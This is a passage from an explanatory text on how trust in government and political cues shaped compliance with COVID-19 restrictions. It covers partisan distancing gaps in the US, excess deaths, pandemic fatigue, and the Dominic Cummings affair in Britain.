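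An order may be needed even if most people have already changed their behaviour voluntarily. It may be meant for those who have not, and the others may not keep going for long on their own. But because the order will seem to have little effect, a government may conclude that it could have managed without one.

Other people agree with a measure and still don't follow it. Researchers estimated that only around 20 percent of people in the UK with symptoms isolated themselves as the rules required. They linked the low figure more to money and care duties than to a lack of motivation. Self-isolation is unusually demanding because it can mean losing pay and finding somebody else to do the shopping or look after a parent, often at a few hours' notice. Most of the benefit also goes to other people, since the person isolating is already ill.

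Wright and colleagues found a similar pattern for the British guidelines in general. The same people reported lower compliance in weeks when they spent more time caring for a friend or relative, or working outside the home. Some may have been doing nothing wrong, because essential workers had to go out and probably found it hard to say they were following advice to stay in. Trusting ministers more would not have given these people sick pay or someone to take over their caring. A government that looks only at the 20 percent may respond with appeals to duty or fines, when many of these people already want to comply.

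### Accepting limits on freedom

Unlike advice on handwashing, restrictions on movement and assembly give the government new powers that it may keep after the danger has passed or use against its critics. Devine and colleagues define trust as people's willingness to make themselves vulnerable to a person or institution that could harm them. By that definition, trust should matter more for measures that give the government more power.

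Bargain and Aminjonov's study offers some support for this, since the gap between high-trust and low-trust regions grew as national rules became stricter. Some widening is to be expected in any case, because a 15 percent difference is larger in absolute terms when movement has fallen by 60 points than when it has fallen by 10. Under the strictest rules, the study also found signs of defiance in low-trust regions in how often people visited parks, which some countries had restricted. Walking in a park carries fairly little risk of infection, so perhaps people most need to believe that the government has a good reason when it bans this.

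In Devine and colleagues' analysis, trust had a correlation of −0.23 with belief in conspiracy theories about COVID-19, about twice as strong as its correlation with compliance. Some believers thought that governments had manufactured the pandemic to control the population, so they saw the loss of freedom as the purpose of the measures. The correlation is partly circular, since believing this about one's own government is already a form of distrust. Still, it suggests that distrust affects people's opinion of a restriction more than whether they follow it.

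The decision rule can include fear of misuse as an added cost. The person in the earlier example had a total of 11.5 and a cost of 10. If permanently losing the freedom in question would count as 40, a trusting person who sees a 1-in-50 chance of that loss adds 0.8 to the cost and still accepts the measure. A distrustful person who sees a 1-in-10 chance adds 4, which brings the cost to 14, and objects. Both believe the same thing about the virus. Warnings alone would win over the distrustful person, who is already inclined to doubt officials, only if they raised the believed risk from 5 percent to almost 7.

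Distrust does not always lead people to want more freedom, however. In low-trust France, many people wanted the government to do more in spring 2020. *Autonomous and policy-induced behavior change during the COVID-19 pandemic* analyses German surveys from April 2020 to April 2022 in which respondents judged whether official information was credible and whether the measures were adequate, insufficient or excessive. The share who found the information credible and the share who found the measures adequate both declined overall, with ups and downs. But a person who no longer thinks the measures adequate may want looser rules, like a protester who wants the bars open, or stricter ones, like the parent of a sick child who wants them shut.

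## What happens when political leaders disagree about the danger?

When leaders contradict each other, people who trust them have to decide which one to believe. In the United States in early 2020, President Trump and some other Republicans played down the coronavirus, while Democratic leaders stressed its dangers. Political scientists call such statements elite cues, meaning signals from prominent people that their followers use to decide what to believe. Governors of both parties ordered people to stay at home that spring, so researchers could compare how Republicans and Democrats responded to similar orders.

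### Phone records from Trump counties

Gollwitzer, Martel and colleagues (2020), in *Partisan differences in physical distancing are linked to health outcomes*, used location data from about 15 million smartphones a day to measure how much people in American counties reduced their general movement and their visits to non-essential businesses between March and May 2020. Counties that had voted for Trump in 2016 distanced 14 percent less than counties that had voted for Clinton. A Johns Hopkins review of the study, published under the same title, gives average reductions of 24 percent in Trump counties and 38 percent in Clinton counties. The 14 percent therefore seems to be a difference in percentage points, which makes the reduction in Trump counties more than a third smaller.

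The gap widened over time, which surprised the researchers, and remained where stay-at-home orders were in force. A county's vote predicted distancing better than its number of cases, population density, income, or racial or age make-up. People also distanced less in counties where more residents watched Fox News, a conservative television channel. Infections and deaths later grew faster in the pro-Trump counties.

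The researchers themselves cautioned that these are correlations, according to *People in the pro-Trump parts of the U.S. stayed at home less* (2020). The Johns Hopkins reviewers add that county data do not show what individual Republicans and Democrats did. Suppose that office workers of both parties cut their movement by 60 percent and everyone else by 10 percent. A county where 56 percent of people work in offices then averages a 38 percent reduction, and one where 28 percent do averages 24 percent. That is exactly the gap between the two kinds of county, even though party makes no difference in this example. Gollwitzer and colleagues adjusted for types of employment, so jobs are unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the reviewers considered the adjustments crude.

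### Party or place?

Democrats are more likely to live in dense cities, which the virus hit hardest at first and where officials acted earlier. In *Polarization and public health*, Allcott, Boxell and colleagues (2020) tried to account for such differences. They counted visits to shops, restaurants and other places from late January to mid-July 2020, using data from about 45 million devices. They compared counties in the same state and week, and adjusted for local cases and deaths, population density, stay-at-home orders, income, occupations and weather.

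The gap shrank but did not disappear. In the week of 6 April, when Americans went out least, a county where Trump had won 81 percent of the vote had 11.5 percent more visits than one where he had won 41 percent. By the week of 11 May, the difference had grown to 15.2 percent. With the same adjustments, there was no such gap in 2019.

These percentages make the gap look larger than it was, because so few visits remained. For every 100 visits in late January, Americans made only about 36 in early April, so 11.5 percent amounts to roughly 4 visits. Republican and Democratic counties had both cut about 60 of every 100 visits.

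Allcott and colleagues also surveyed 2,000 adults in early April. After adjustment for demographics and location, strong Democrats reported cutting their contact with other people by 72 percent and strong Republicans by 68 percent. Their beliefs differed more, with strong Democrats putting their chance of catching the virus within a month, if they did not distance, at 60.5 percent and strong Republicans at 49.6 percent. Strong Democrats predicted about 231,000 new American cases in April, and strong Republicans predicted 174,000.

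People sometimes give pollsters the answer that suits their party even when they privately think otherwise. To check for this, the researchers offered half the respondents a chance to win up to $100 for predicting the number of cases accurately. The offer did not shrink the partisan gap in predictions, although payment did shrink the gap on an openly political question. Respondents therefore seem to have believed what they said about the virus.

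The earlier decision rule may explain why a clear difference in belief might go with a small difference in behaviour. If the invented person's believed risk falls from 5 to 4.1 percent, the same proportional difference as between the two parties, the total drops from 11.5 to about 10.15. This person still complies, because the total is just above the cost of 10, but someone whose cost is 11 no longer does.

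Joshua Clinton, a political scientist, and his colleagues followed individuals' behaviour for longer, in a survey of more than a million adults. Republicans and Democrats were about equally worried in March, according to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt researchers discover strong correlation between partisanship and social mobility* (2020). Republicans' worry began to decline in April, and they returned to social activities sooner. By September they were taking part in nearly twice as many social activities a day as Democrats. The researchers compared people within the same state, so varying state rules cannot explain these differences. They recruited respondents from among people who had just answered another online poll (Penn Today, *Partisanship and pandemic*), then weighted the answers to represent the country.

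A different survey found a smaller gap. Over the first 13 months of the pandemic, Republicans reported an average of 6.6 contacts a day and Democrats 5.3, according to *Partisan differences in health behaviors can impact respiratory disease dynamics*. Among people who reported contacts, 55 percent of Republicans and 66 percent of Democrats wore masks. Some of the contacts were presumably at work, where people have less choice about whom they see than they do in their social lives.

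Party also seems to have mattered more than personal hardship. *Political Beliefs and Legitimacy of Government Restrictions During the COVID-19 Pandemic* cites a survey of 6,383 American adults in which party predicted support for restrictions better than losing a job or wages did.

### Advice and orders from governors

American governors issued stay-at-home orders at different times, and a few never did. Goldstein and Wiedemann (2021), in *Who Do You Trust?*, used these differences to estimate how the orders affected movement, with a difference-in-differences design that compared counties under an order with counties without one. The estimate is sound only if movement in both groups would have followed parallel trends without the orders.

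Orders reduced the distance people travelled by about 24 percent in the average county. The effect was 11 to 12 percent smaller for every additional 10 percentage points of the vote that Trump had won. This gap was about half as large where a Republican governor had given the order. In Pennsylvania, which had a Democratic governor, Republican counties reduced their travel much less than Democratic ones. The difference was much smaller in neighbouring Ohio, where the Republican governor, Mike DeWine, had acted early and forcefully.

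This result is not firm. In some versions of the analysis the governor's party made no statistically significant difference, and states with Republican governors differ from other states in many ways. But *Political polarization, social fragmentation, and cooperation during a pandemic* (Cornelson and Miloucheva, 2020) found something similar in survey data. People complied less when the governor came from the party they opposed, especially in states where that party's supporters were more hostile.

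*Political partisanship influences behavioral responses to governors' recommendations for COVID-19 prevention* (Grossman, Kim and colleagues, 2020) found a very different pattern for advice. The study recorded when each governor first urged people on Twitter to stay at home in March 2020, and measured how much longer phones then stayed at home. Republican and Democratic counties responded about equally to Democratic governors. When the governor was a Republican, time at home rose by about 29 minutes a day in the typical Democratic county but by only 4 minutes in the typical Republican one.

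Grossman and colleagues suggest that a warning is especially convincing to the other side when it goes against the speaker's own party. A Republican governor who contradicted Trump had no obvious partisan reason to do so, which may have led Democrats to take the warning more seriously. Republicans may have been hearing the opposite from a president they trusted at least as much as the governor.

Differences in method may explain part of the conflict between the two studies. One measured distance travelled until 19 April, and the other measured time spent at home during March. The typical Republican governor also began urging people to stay at home only a day before ordering them to, compared with six or seven days for the typical Democrat, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the advice from that of the order. In both studies, however, people in Republican counties responded to their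 governors on average, so state officials could still influence behaviour despite the dispute among national leaders.

Neighbours also seem to have influenced compliance. Goldstein and Wiedemann measured the strength of community ties by indicators such as voter turnout and the number of charities and congregations. Counties with stronger ties generally complied more, but strong ties also widened the gap between Republican and Democratic counties in all but one version of the analysis. Social pressure can discourage compliance in a town where most people think the measure is foolish, although the decision rule treats it as a reason to comply.

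### Did the leaders cause the split?

Republican leaders may have persuaded their voters that the danger was small, or they may have said what those voters already thought. If leaders caused the split, it should have followed their statements and been widest among the people who heard them most. If the split came from lasting differences between voters, such as Republicans' lower trust in scientists, it should have existed from the start and appeared in other emergencies.

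Joshua Clinton's respondents diverged by party in April, when national leaders were taking opposing positions, and the gap was widest among those who consumed the most news. *The Emergent Partisan Gap in Social Distancing*, by Fleming-Wood, Margalit and Schaffner, cites research showing that Republicans searched online for hand sanitizer less while their leaders minimised the virus, and more once Trump declared a national emergency. Allcott and colleagues cite three studies in which people's exposure to different news sources was close to random, and those who got news that played down the risk distanced less. This is better evidence than the correlation between watching Fox News and distancing, because people who choose a conservative channel probably already differ from other viewers.

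But Democrats and Republicans may have differed before April. *Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes in the early stages* reports a survey from late March in which Democrats were already more worried than Republicans and more likely to have changed their behaviour. Leaders could still have influenced this difference, because the Trump administration had been comparing the virus to seasonal flu since January.

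Goldstein and Wiedemann think that distrust of science and of large government programmes mattered more than imitation of Trump. They note that Republicans were already less likely to get vaccinated or to evacuate before a hurricane. Counties where more Medicare and Medicaid patients had had a flu vaccine in 2017 also reduced their movement more under stay-at-home orders. Trump became more openly opposed to the measures only after the period they studied, and many Republican governors had taken the virus seriously by then. This evidence makes it unlikely that people were only following their leaders. Still, a president can cast doubt on a danger without opposing the measures against it, and politicians may also have encouraged the older distrust of science. Goldstein and Wiedemann accept that imitation may have played some part.

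Experiments can keep a message the same and change only who delivers it. *Correlates of COVID-19 Preventative Behaviors before and after Vaccination Availability* describes one in which conservatives became more trusting when a Republican delivered a message in favour of distancing. Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023), in *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters*, cite another, by Pink and colleagues, in which cues from Republican leaders increased Republicans' intention to get vaccinated. Leaders can evidently influence their followers' attitudes, but people don't always do what they say they intend to do, and outside an experiment they hear other leaders contradict the message.

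*Comorbidities, sociodemographic factors, and determinants of health on COVID-19 fatalities* cites research on earlier pandemics in which Republicans were less likely than Democrats to get flu vaccines. If that was true of swine flu in 2009, when Barack Obama was president, Republicans were the less cautious party under both Obama and Trump, which fits the idea of a lasting difference between the parties. But Republicans had a partisan reason for doubt both times, since the official advice came from a Democratic president in 2009 and their own president was questioning the danger in 2020. A better test would be how Republicans respond when a Republican president strongly supports a measure. Goldstein and Wiedemann cite research by Krupenkin in which people were more likely to get vaccinated when the president belonged to their own party, so a clear warning from Trump might well have had a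 large effect.

In Canada, by contrast, politicians from all the main federal parties treated the virus as a serious danger in the spring of 2020, and their supporters did not divide over it as Americans did. Austria, where every party in parliament backed the lockdown, was similar. Both cases fit the view that leaders influence public opinion, but voters in these countries may already have been less hostile to each other, which would make agreement easier for leaders and voters alike. An early consensus can also weaken, as it did in New Zealand, where support later faded faster among opposition voters.

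If leaders' statements sustain a partisan split in behavior, the split should narrow when those statements become less uniform. By July 2020, Trump had worn a mask in public and some Republican governors were requiring masks. *Pandemic Politics* (2021), an exploratory analysis of county phone records from March to August 2020, found that partisan differences in movement grew at the outbreak and then faded as party leaders' messages became mixed. But *A tale of two pandemics* (Fan, Orhun and Turjeman, 2023), which used phone data and 13,334 survey responses, found a gap that persisted until February 2021, even among people at heightened risk of death. Joshua Clinton also found a large partisan gap in social activities in September 2020, so the split probably had not disappeared over the summer. People who have settled on a view of a danger may not change it just because a leader changes tone.

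Local conditions may have changed some people's minds. In *Association of Republican partisanship with US citizens' mobility*, Barbalat and Franck (2022) found that Republican partisanship was associated with more movement when restrictions tightened but less when deaths rose. This suggests that Republicans were reacting to the danger while resisting the rules. However, Joshua Clinton's team found little sign that rising local infections, hospital admissions or deaths made Republicans reduce their social activities.

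Many Republican voters were already inclined to doubt health experts, so their leaders were probably not the only cause of the split. But what the leaders said seems to have affected when those voters acted on their doubts and how far they went.

### The cost in lives

Part of the cost of disagreement was economic. Each further reduction in contact is harder than the last, so a society can achieve the same total reduction at lower cost if everyone cuts contact moderately than if half the people cut it a lot and the other half a little. Allcott and colleagues estimated the extra cost of uneven distancing at about $2.7 billion a year for the United States, or some $8 per person. The estimate holds the total amount of distancing constant, so it excludes any extra illness and death.

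In the United States, the partisan pattern of deaths changed during the first year of the pandemic. *The evolving roles of US political partisanship and social vulnerability* reports that the virus first hit Democratic-leaning cities with many international connections. Between October 2020 and February 2021, Republican-leaning counties with loose mask rules had death rates up to three times those of Democratic-leaning counties, even after adjustment for several kinds of social disadvantage. In Brazil, President Jair Bolsonaro dismissed the danger. *Presidential election results in 2018-2022 and its association with excess mortality* (Lima, Costa and colleagues, 2024) found that excess deaths peaked higher in municipalities that gave him a larger share of their votes. Neither study shows how the people who died had voted.

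Wallace and colleagues matched 538,159 deaths in Florida and Ohio between 2018 and 2021 to voter records from 2017. They then calculated excess deaths, the number above what they expected from the pattern of 2018 and 2019. Until the end of March 2021, before vaccination was open to all adults, the excess death rate was about the same for Republicans and Democrats. From April to December, deaths were 25.8 percent above the expected number among Republicans and 18.1 percent above it among Democrats. Adjusted for age and state, the gap was 7.7 percentage points, or 43 percent of the Democratic rate. It was larger in counties with lower vaccination rates.

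Their earlier working paper, *Excess Death Rates for Republicans and Democrats During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, put the gap after vaccines at 10.4 percentage points, or 153 percent. The gap in points fell by about a quarter between the two versions, while the percentage fell by almost three quarters. Most of the drop in the percentage came from the estimated excess death rate for Democrats, which rose from about 7 percent to 18 percent. The gap in points is therefore the safer number to quote.

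Wallace and colleagues did not know who had been vaccinated or what people had died of, and their national source of death records missed about a sixth of all deaths. Nearly all of the gap between the parties came from Ohio, with little difference in Florida. Among people aged 65 to 74, Democrats had the higher excess death rate. Republicans may also have differed from Democrats in medical conditions, income or health insurance, any of which could have mattered more when new variants arrived.

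If less distancing caused more deaths among Republicans, a gap between the parties' death rates should have appeared before vaccines, but none did. Perhaps more Democrats lived in crowded places, where their greater caution only offset their greater exposure. The comparison may also miss some deaths caused by less distancing, because people who ignore distancing rules can infect neighbours of either party and raise both death rates. A vaccine mainly protects the person who takes it, so a difference in vaccination is more likely to produce a difference between the parties' death rates.

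*The political polarization of health outcomes in the USA* (Elder and O'Brian, 2026) gives another reason for caution. In a national sample of Americans born around 1980, people who called themselves very conservative were 1.1 percentage points more likely to die of disease between 2020 and 2022 than people who called themselves very liberal. Leaving out deaths from COVID-19 reduced the gap only to 0.8 points, though this figure could be due to chance. Conservatives' health had already been getting worse relative to liberals' in the 2010s. In a 2024 survey, people on the right were less likely to trust their own doctor.

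Some of the excess deaths among Republicans may therefore have come from heart disease or cancer. But general health tends to change slowly, and the gap in Ohio and Florida opened within months of vaccines becoming available, so these diseases are unlikely to explain all of it. Elder and O'Brian's sample was also much younger, with most people in their early forties, while the median age at death in the voter records was 78.

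## How quickly do trust and compliance fade?

Americans of different parties dropped their precautions at different times, but many governments feared that everyone would eventually tire of them and stop. The psychologists Stephen Reicher and John Drury recount in *Pandemic fatigue?* (The BMJ, 2021) how this fear served in Britain as a reason to delay the first restrictions in March 2020, to delay a short lockdown that scientific advisers called for that September, and to loosen the rules at Christmas. A government that expects compliance to run out will want to save restrictions for the worst weeks, but if people can keep complying, waiting only gives the danger time to grow.

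Trust in the government can fade too, though not necessarily at the same speed as compliance.

### Masks and distancing went separate ways

Anna Petherick helps run an Oxford project that records how strict each government's COVID-19 rules were. In *Flagging vs. rising adherence*, she describes noticing in August 2020 that people in many countries had gradually begun to move around more while the rules stayed strict, and that movement had then levelled off well below normal. She and her colleagues later analysed 238,797 survey responses from 14 countries and phone-location data from 124 countries, covering March to December 2020.

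The starting point was the month after each country's first compulsory measure, and the estimates allow for later changes in how strict the rules were. After five to six months, avoidance of gatherings was 0.68 points lower on a five-point scale. It then recovered slightly, to 0.54 points below the starting level after seven to eight months. Mask wearing rose throughout and was 0.99 points higher by the end.

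Distancing declined much more in phone data than in surveys. At the lowest point, self-reported distancing was 15 percent below its starting level, while the extra time people spent at home had fallen by 44 percent. After adjusting for death rates, the weather and public interest in the virus, the declines were 12 and 35 percent. Some people probably overstated their caution, but a five-point scale is also a coarse measure of small changes, such as a few more trips a week.

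Petherick thinks the contrast between mask-wearing and distancing supports the idea of fatigue. People get used to wearing a mask, as they do to wearing a seat belt, but staying away from friends may get harder over time. She argues that if people had mainly been responding to the danger, the two behaviours would have risen and fallen together.

That last step is doubtful because distancing is a much greater burden than wearing a mask. The hypothetical person in the earlier decision rule stays at home at a believed risk of 5 percent. At 3.5 percent, the total drops to 9.25, below the burden of 10 for staying at home, and the person goes out. If a mask averts only a fifth of the harm but has a burden of just 3, its total falls from 7 to 6.1, so the person keeps wearing it. A fall in perceived danger can therefore reduce distancing without affecting masks, even if nobody is tired. Masks also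 became easier to buy after the shortages of early 2020, and some people may have worn one so that they could go out. Even an easy habit can lapse, as carrying a gas mask did in wartime Britain when no gas attack came.

Distancing declined more slowly in countries where people trusted strangers. About six months in, visits to shops and places of recreation had risen by 15.5 percentage points more in low-trust countries than in high-trust ones. Trust in institutions made no clear difference to the decline. The link with trust in strangers fits Levi's idea of contingent consent. But high-trust countries had distanced less at the start, by about 14 points on the same measure, so they had less distancing to give up. By the end, the two groups were distancing about equally.

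### Two waves in Hong Kong

Hong Kong brought its third wave of infections, which began in July 2020, under control within two months, but the fourth, which began in late October, lasted at least five. An early version of a study by Du, Wang and colleagues estimated from weekly telephone surveys and phone data that compliance was 1.5 to 5.5 percent lower in the fourth wave than in the third.

Even a small drop in caution can matter. Suppose each infected person infects one other on average, so the number of new cases stays level. If people become slightly less careful and the average rises to 1.04, new cases will be about 80 percent higher after 15 rounds of infection, or roughly two and a half months if each round takes five days.

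The effect of fatigue in Hong Kong is much less certain. The published version, *Pandemic fatigue impedes mitigation of COVID-19 in Hong Kong* (2022), estimates that the fourth wave would have been 14 percent smaller without fatigue, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 81 percent smaller to 53 percent larger. The study also found that people still responded to danger, with almost 4 percent more people avoiding social gatherings for every 100 additional daily cases.

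Other research from the city is consistent with some decline in distancing. *Population Adherence to Infection Control Behaviors during Hong Kong's First and Third* compared surveys from March and December 2020 and found that mask wearing and hand hygiene held up while distancing declined significantly, despite rising cases and deaths. *Genomic epidemiology of SARS-CoV-2 under an elimination strategy in Hong Kong* traced infections through the virus's genes and found that a larger share spread through social contact in the fourth wave than in the third. The paper interprets this as a sign that prolonged restrictions work less well, though people may also have had other reasons to meet indoors as winter approached.

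### Were people tired?

In autumn 2020, Susan Michie, Robert West and Nigel Harvey argued in The BMJ that "fatigue" was the wrong word for what was happening in Britain (*The concept of “fatigue” in tackling covid-19*). The word can mean tiredness, a loss of ability after long effort, or distress from prolonged exposure to something unpleasant, and they found little evidence that any of these was reducing adherence. In a large University College London study, the share of people who said they followed most of the rules had stayed high since March. The share who said they followed all of them fell at first but had barely changed since July. People still intended to comply, and reported wellbeing had improved after the first wave.

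Michie and her colleagues acknowledged that adherence was too low in places. Self-isolation was the main example, but adherence there seemed to have been low from the beginning, so people gradually tiring could not be the cause. They thought that hardship, confusing rules and loss of trust could all reduce adherence, but saw no reason to call any of these fatigue. Reicher and Drury called non-adherence "a matter of practicality, not psychology".

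These findings seem to contradict Petherick's because the studies measured different things. Suppose the rules allow four outings a week in April and a cautious person makes two. In August the rules allow six, and the same person makes five. A British survey would record that this person never broke a rule. But outings have risen by three while the limit has risen by two, so a study that adjusts for the strictness of the rules would record a fall in adherence. In the first weeks, many people were probably more careful than the law required, and they could later drop that extra caution while still obeying the rules.

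Neither side had measured tiredness itself over time. In *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale*, Lilleholt, Zettler and colleagues (2023) tried to do so with a short questionnaire. They used factor analysis, which finds groups of statements that people tend to answer in similar ways, to select six statements from a larger set they had written. Three are about tiredness with news and talk about COVID-19, such as being sick of hearing about it. The other three are about behaviour, such as feeling strained by all the rules. People rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7.

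In 34,582 survey responses from Denmark and Germany, average pandemic fatigue rose from October 2020 to March 2021 and then fell until September 2021, though in Germany it levelled off before falling. The pattern was similar after accounting for infections, deaths and the strictness of the rules. Fatigue can therefore ease before a pandemic is over, which counts against any theory in which patience simply runs out.

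People who scored higher on fatigue also reported less distancing, hand washing and mask wearing. Before adjustment for other attitudes, fatigue accounted for roughly 4 percent of the variation in distancing in Denmark and 10 percent in Germany. Fatigue was more strongly related to how well people kept up with pandemic news, which is not surprising because half of the fatigue scale measures whether they are tired of hearing about the pandemic.

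These comparisons are mostly between different people. Lilleholt and colleagues also followed a panel of Danes and found that people paid slightly less attention to hygiene and news when they were more fatigued than usual. They found no comparable result for distancing or masks, so the panel offers only weak support for the claim that growing fatigue caused the decline in distancing. Some people who score high on the fatigue scale may have disliked the measures from the start. Distrust of institutions was one of the strongest correlates of fatigue in both countries, and someone who has never believed the government can easily agree that they are tired of its rules.

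An experiment with 1,584 Americans provides more direct evidence of causation. One group wrote about things that had recently made them less motivated to follow health advice, and another about things that had made them more motivated. The first group then scored 0.47 points higher on the fatigue scale and had slightly weaker intentions to comply, averaging 5.65 against the other group's 5.94. But writing about reasons not to comply could weaken intentions without making anyone more tired. Lilleholt and colleagues distinguish fatigue from a lack of motivation, giving the example of a person who stops distancing because it seems useless. The experiment changed motivation, so it cannot show that exhaustion has the same effect.

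People can also feel tired of emergency measures and still comply. In a survey shortly after Hong Kong's fourth wave, 43.7 percent of respondents reported high fatigue, according to *COVID-19 pandemic fatigue and its sociodemographic and psycho-behavioral correlates*. Yet compliance fell by an estimated 5.5 percent at most between the third and fourth waves. The difference is large, although the share reporting high fatigue depends on what counts as high, since the survey used a single question.

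Many people got tired of the restrictions, and the most tired tended to be less careful, but nobody has shown that tiredness explains most of the decline in distancing. Changes in perceived risk, money, habit and trust could each have contributed. In March 2020, British officials had little evidence that people would stop complying within weeks. Heneghan and Jefferson (2025), in *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published*, report that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry later described behavioural fatigue as one of several scientific assumptions that proved incorrect, and they criticise the Inquiry for not asking why people had accepted those assumptions.

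### Opposition voters lose patience first

Trust often rose quickly at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic and then fell, a pattern that *Trust, Governance, and the Covid‐19 Pandemic* calls a boom-and-bust cycle. In Switzerland, trust in institutions was also high early in the 2009 influenza pandemic but had fallen widely a year later.

In New Zealand, a national survey of more than 40,000 adults was running from late 2019 to October 2020, with different people answering each day. When the government announced a lockdown on 23 March 2020, satisfaction with the government immediately rose by 1.7 points out of 10 among voters for the opposition National Party, and by 0.7 points among voters for the governing Labour Party, who were more satisfied to begin with. Labour voters remained more satisfied than before the announcement throughout the five months the researchers examined. National voters'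 satisfaction returned to its earlier level after about 60 days, some two weeks before the last domestic restrictions ended. Their satisfaction with the economy also fell, from 5.3 to 4.1 out of 10 in about 66 days.

Part of this difference may arise because the researchers grouped people by how they intended to vote when they answered the survey. A National supporter who switched to Labour because he was pleased with the government would have counted as a Labour voter from then on, leaving the less satisfied people in the National group. Support for National fell over those months, so some people probably switched.

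Unlike satisfaction with the government, trust in politicians in general stayed higher for five months among both groups. In the following year's survey, about 85 percent of respondents strongly agreed that they would follow any guidelines from the Ministry of Health. A country can evidently keep cooperating even when opposition voters lose their enthusiasm for the government.

### When a rule-maker breaks the rules

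In Britain, the share of people who trusted the government to control the spread of COVID-19 fell from 69 to 51 percent over six weeks in the spring of 2020, according to King's College London's *Coronavirus growing divisions over UK government response*.

On 22 May, newspapers reported that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, had travelled 420 km to a family estate during the lockdown with his child and his wife, who had suspected COVID-19. Other officials who had broken the rules had apologised and resigned. Cummings did neither at the time, and the government defended him.

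*The Cummings effect* (Fancourt, Steptoe and Wright, 2020) tracked confidence in the government's handling of the pandemic, using 220,755 responses from 40,597 people in the UCL study between 24 April and 11 June 2020. Respondents rated their confidence from 1 to 7. In England, it dropped by about 0.4 points between 21 and 25 May, according to The London Economic. The fall was steepest on 25 May, when Cummings gave a televised statement, and confidence had not recovered by mid-June.

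The passage of time alone is unlikely to explain why people in England lost confidence in their government. People in Scotland and Wales, who rated their own governments, had lived with the pandemic for just as long but showed no similar fall. English respondents also did not lose confidence in the health service or in their access to food and medicine, so they had not simply become more pessimistic about everything.

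It is harder to say how much of the damage Cummings alone caused. English confidence had already fallen after the government announced on 10 May that it would start easing the lockdown, and had then steadied. Robert Dingwall, a sociologist quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to non-peer reviewed survey about the Cummings effect*, suggested that the journey may have been a "last straw" after earlier breaches by other public figures. He doubted that the breach by Scotland's chief medical officer, who had to resign, had done the same harm, partly because the response was decisive. Refusing to punish the offender may therefore have damaged trust in the government more than the offence did.

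The effect on behaviour is much less clear than the effect on trust. Adherence in England was already declining before the Cummings story broke. Fancourt and colleagues found that the gap with Scotland and Wales widened over the next three weeks, but England was also relaxing its rules sooner, which could have made people there less careful. *Has there been a “Cummings effect” on lockdown compliance?* (Calcea, 2020) cites Apple phone data showing that driving and walking rose sharply in the UK while the story was in the news. But people in England had just gained the right to unlimited outdoor exercise, and Calcea warns that a causal link is hard to prove.

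Anger may have made some people more careful. Jackson, Bradford and colleagues (2020), in *Public compliance and COVID-19*, surveyed about 1,000 people in ten British cities in early June. Of those who had heard about Cummings's journey, 84 percent thought it unjustified and 68 percent said it had made them angry. People who thought they could bend the rules complied less, and they tended to believe that the powerful bent them too. But respondents who were angry with Cummings were more likely to keep their distance than the rest. People who already cared about the rules had more reason to be angry, so the anger may not have caused their caution. Still, the result shows why compliance need not fall as much as trust, since people can follow a rule partly out of contempt for someone who broke it.

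### Trust that fell and rose again

Trust did not keep falling through the next two winters, as it would have if it simply wore out with time. *Public trust in the Government to control the spread of COVID-19* (Boehm, Boadu and colleagues, 2023) reports eight surveys of a panel of smartphone users in England between October 2020 and December 2021. The table shows the share of respondents in the statistical analysis who trusted the government a great deal or a fair amount to control the virus.

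| Survey dates | Situation in England | Share who trusted the government |
|---|---|---|
| 14–22 October 2020 | New three-tier system of local restrictions | 29% |
| 12–23 November 2020 | Second national lockdown | 31% |
| 28 December 2020 – 6 January 2021 | Very high case numbers, third lockdown about to begin | 29% |
| 1–15 February 2021 | Third lockdown, vaccination under way | 40% |
| 15–31 March 2021 | Low case numbers, restrictions starting to ease | 45% |
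| 1–18 July 2021 | Last legal limits on contact about to end, cases rising | 36% |
| 31 August – 13 September 2021 | No legal limits on social contact | 38% |
| 25 November – 13 December 2021 | Omicron variant spreading, some restrictions returning | 32% |

Trust never returned to the level of spring 2020, but it rose by about half during a third lockdown that followed months of restrictions. Boehm and colleagues attribute the rise to the successful start of vaccination and to a lockdown that brought the government closer to public opinion. They link the later decline to the government lifting restrictions while cases were rising, and to the first allegations of parties in government buildings during the 2020 lockdowns. These explanations are plausible, but several things changed between surveys and the study cannot separate their effects. Only 873 of the 1,899 people who answered the first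 survey completed all eight.

Public support for the new national lockdown in January 2021 was very high even though trust in the government was close to its lowest. At the low point in the table, at the turn of the year, fewer than a third of respondents trusted the government to control the virus. In polling from January that Boehm and colleagues cite, 85 percent of the public supported the lockdown, and 77 percent thought it had come too late.

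Many of those who distrusted the government wanted it to do more. Across the eight surveys, slightly over half of all answers were that the measures did not go far enough, and only about one in seven that they went too far. Trust in the government was 18 percent in the first group and 22 percent in the second, compared with 76 percent among people who thought the measures about right. People who think the rules are too weak may well take more precautions than the rules require. A government that interprets falling trust as a demand for fewer restrictions could relax its rules against the wishes of most of the people who distrust it.

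Trust varied by party in England, as it did in New Zealand. About 63 percent of answers from supporters of the governing Conservatives expressed trust, compared with 18 percent from Labour supporters. Conservatives tend to be more opposed to state restrictions, but loyalty to the party in power seems to have influenced their trust more.

### A generation's trust

Anger over rule-breaking lasted longer than the rules. In November 2025, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that allegations against ministers and advisers had caused great distress and undermined public confidence, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*. This official judgement is about what happened during the pandemic and does not show how much trust people have lost permanently.

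Even in the short run, experience of the virus affected trust differently across countries. *Social and political trust diverge during a crisis* cites research in which people exposed to COVID-19 became more trusting of each other in Italy and South Korea but less so in China. In Sweden, trust in both people and institutions rose, even among groups politically distant from the ruling parties. Because the first effects varied so much, there is little reason to expect the same lasting effect everywhere.

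Young people may be the most likely to carry a loss of trust into later life. Boehm and colleagues cite Aksoy's *The Political Scar of Epidemics* as evidence that the pandemic damaged young people's confidence in political institutions and leaders. In their own surveys, respondents under 30 expressed trust in 23 percent of answers, compared with 55 percent among those over 65. But young adults in England were also less likely to support the Conservatives, and the gap shrank but did not disappear when the analysis allowed for party and other differences. A gap between young and old in 2021 could also close as the young grow older, so to learn whether the loss of trust lasts, researchers would have to compare this generation at 40 or 50 with earlier generations at the same age.

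## Did people accept wartime rules against dangers and shortages they could not see?

During the pandemic, people could eventually compare official warnings with the illness around them. In the Second World War, people had less evidence by which to judge some rules. The British government asked people to carry masks against poison gas attacks that never came, and the American government rationed petrol in places that had plenty of it.

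### Gas masks without gas

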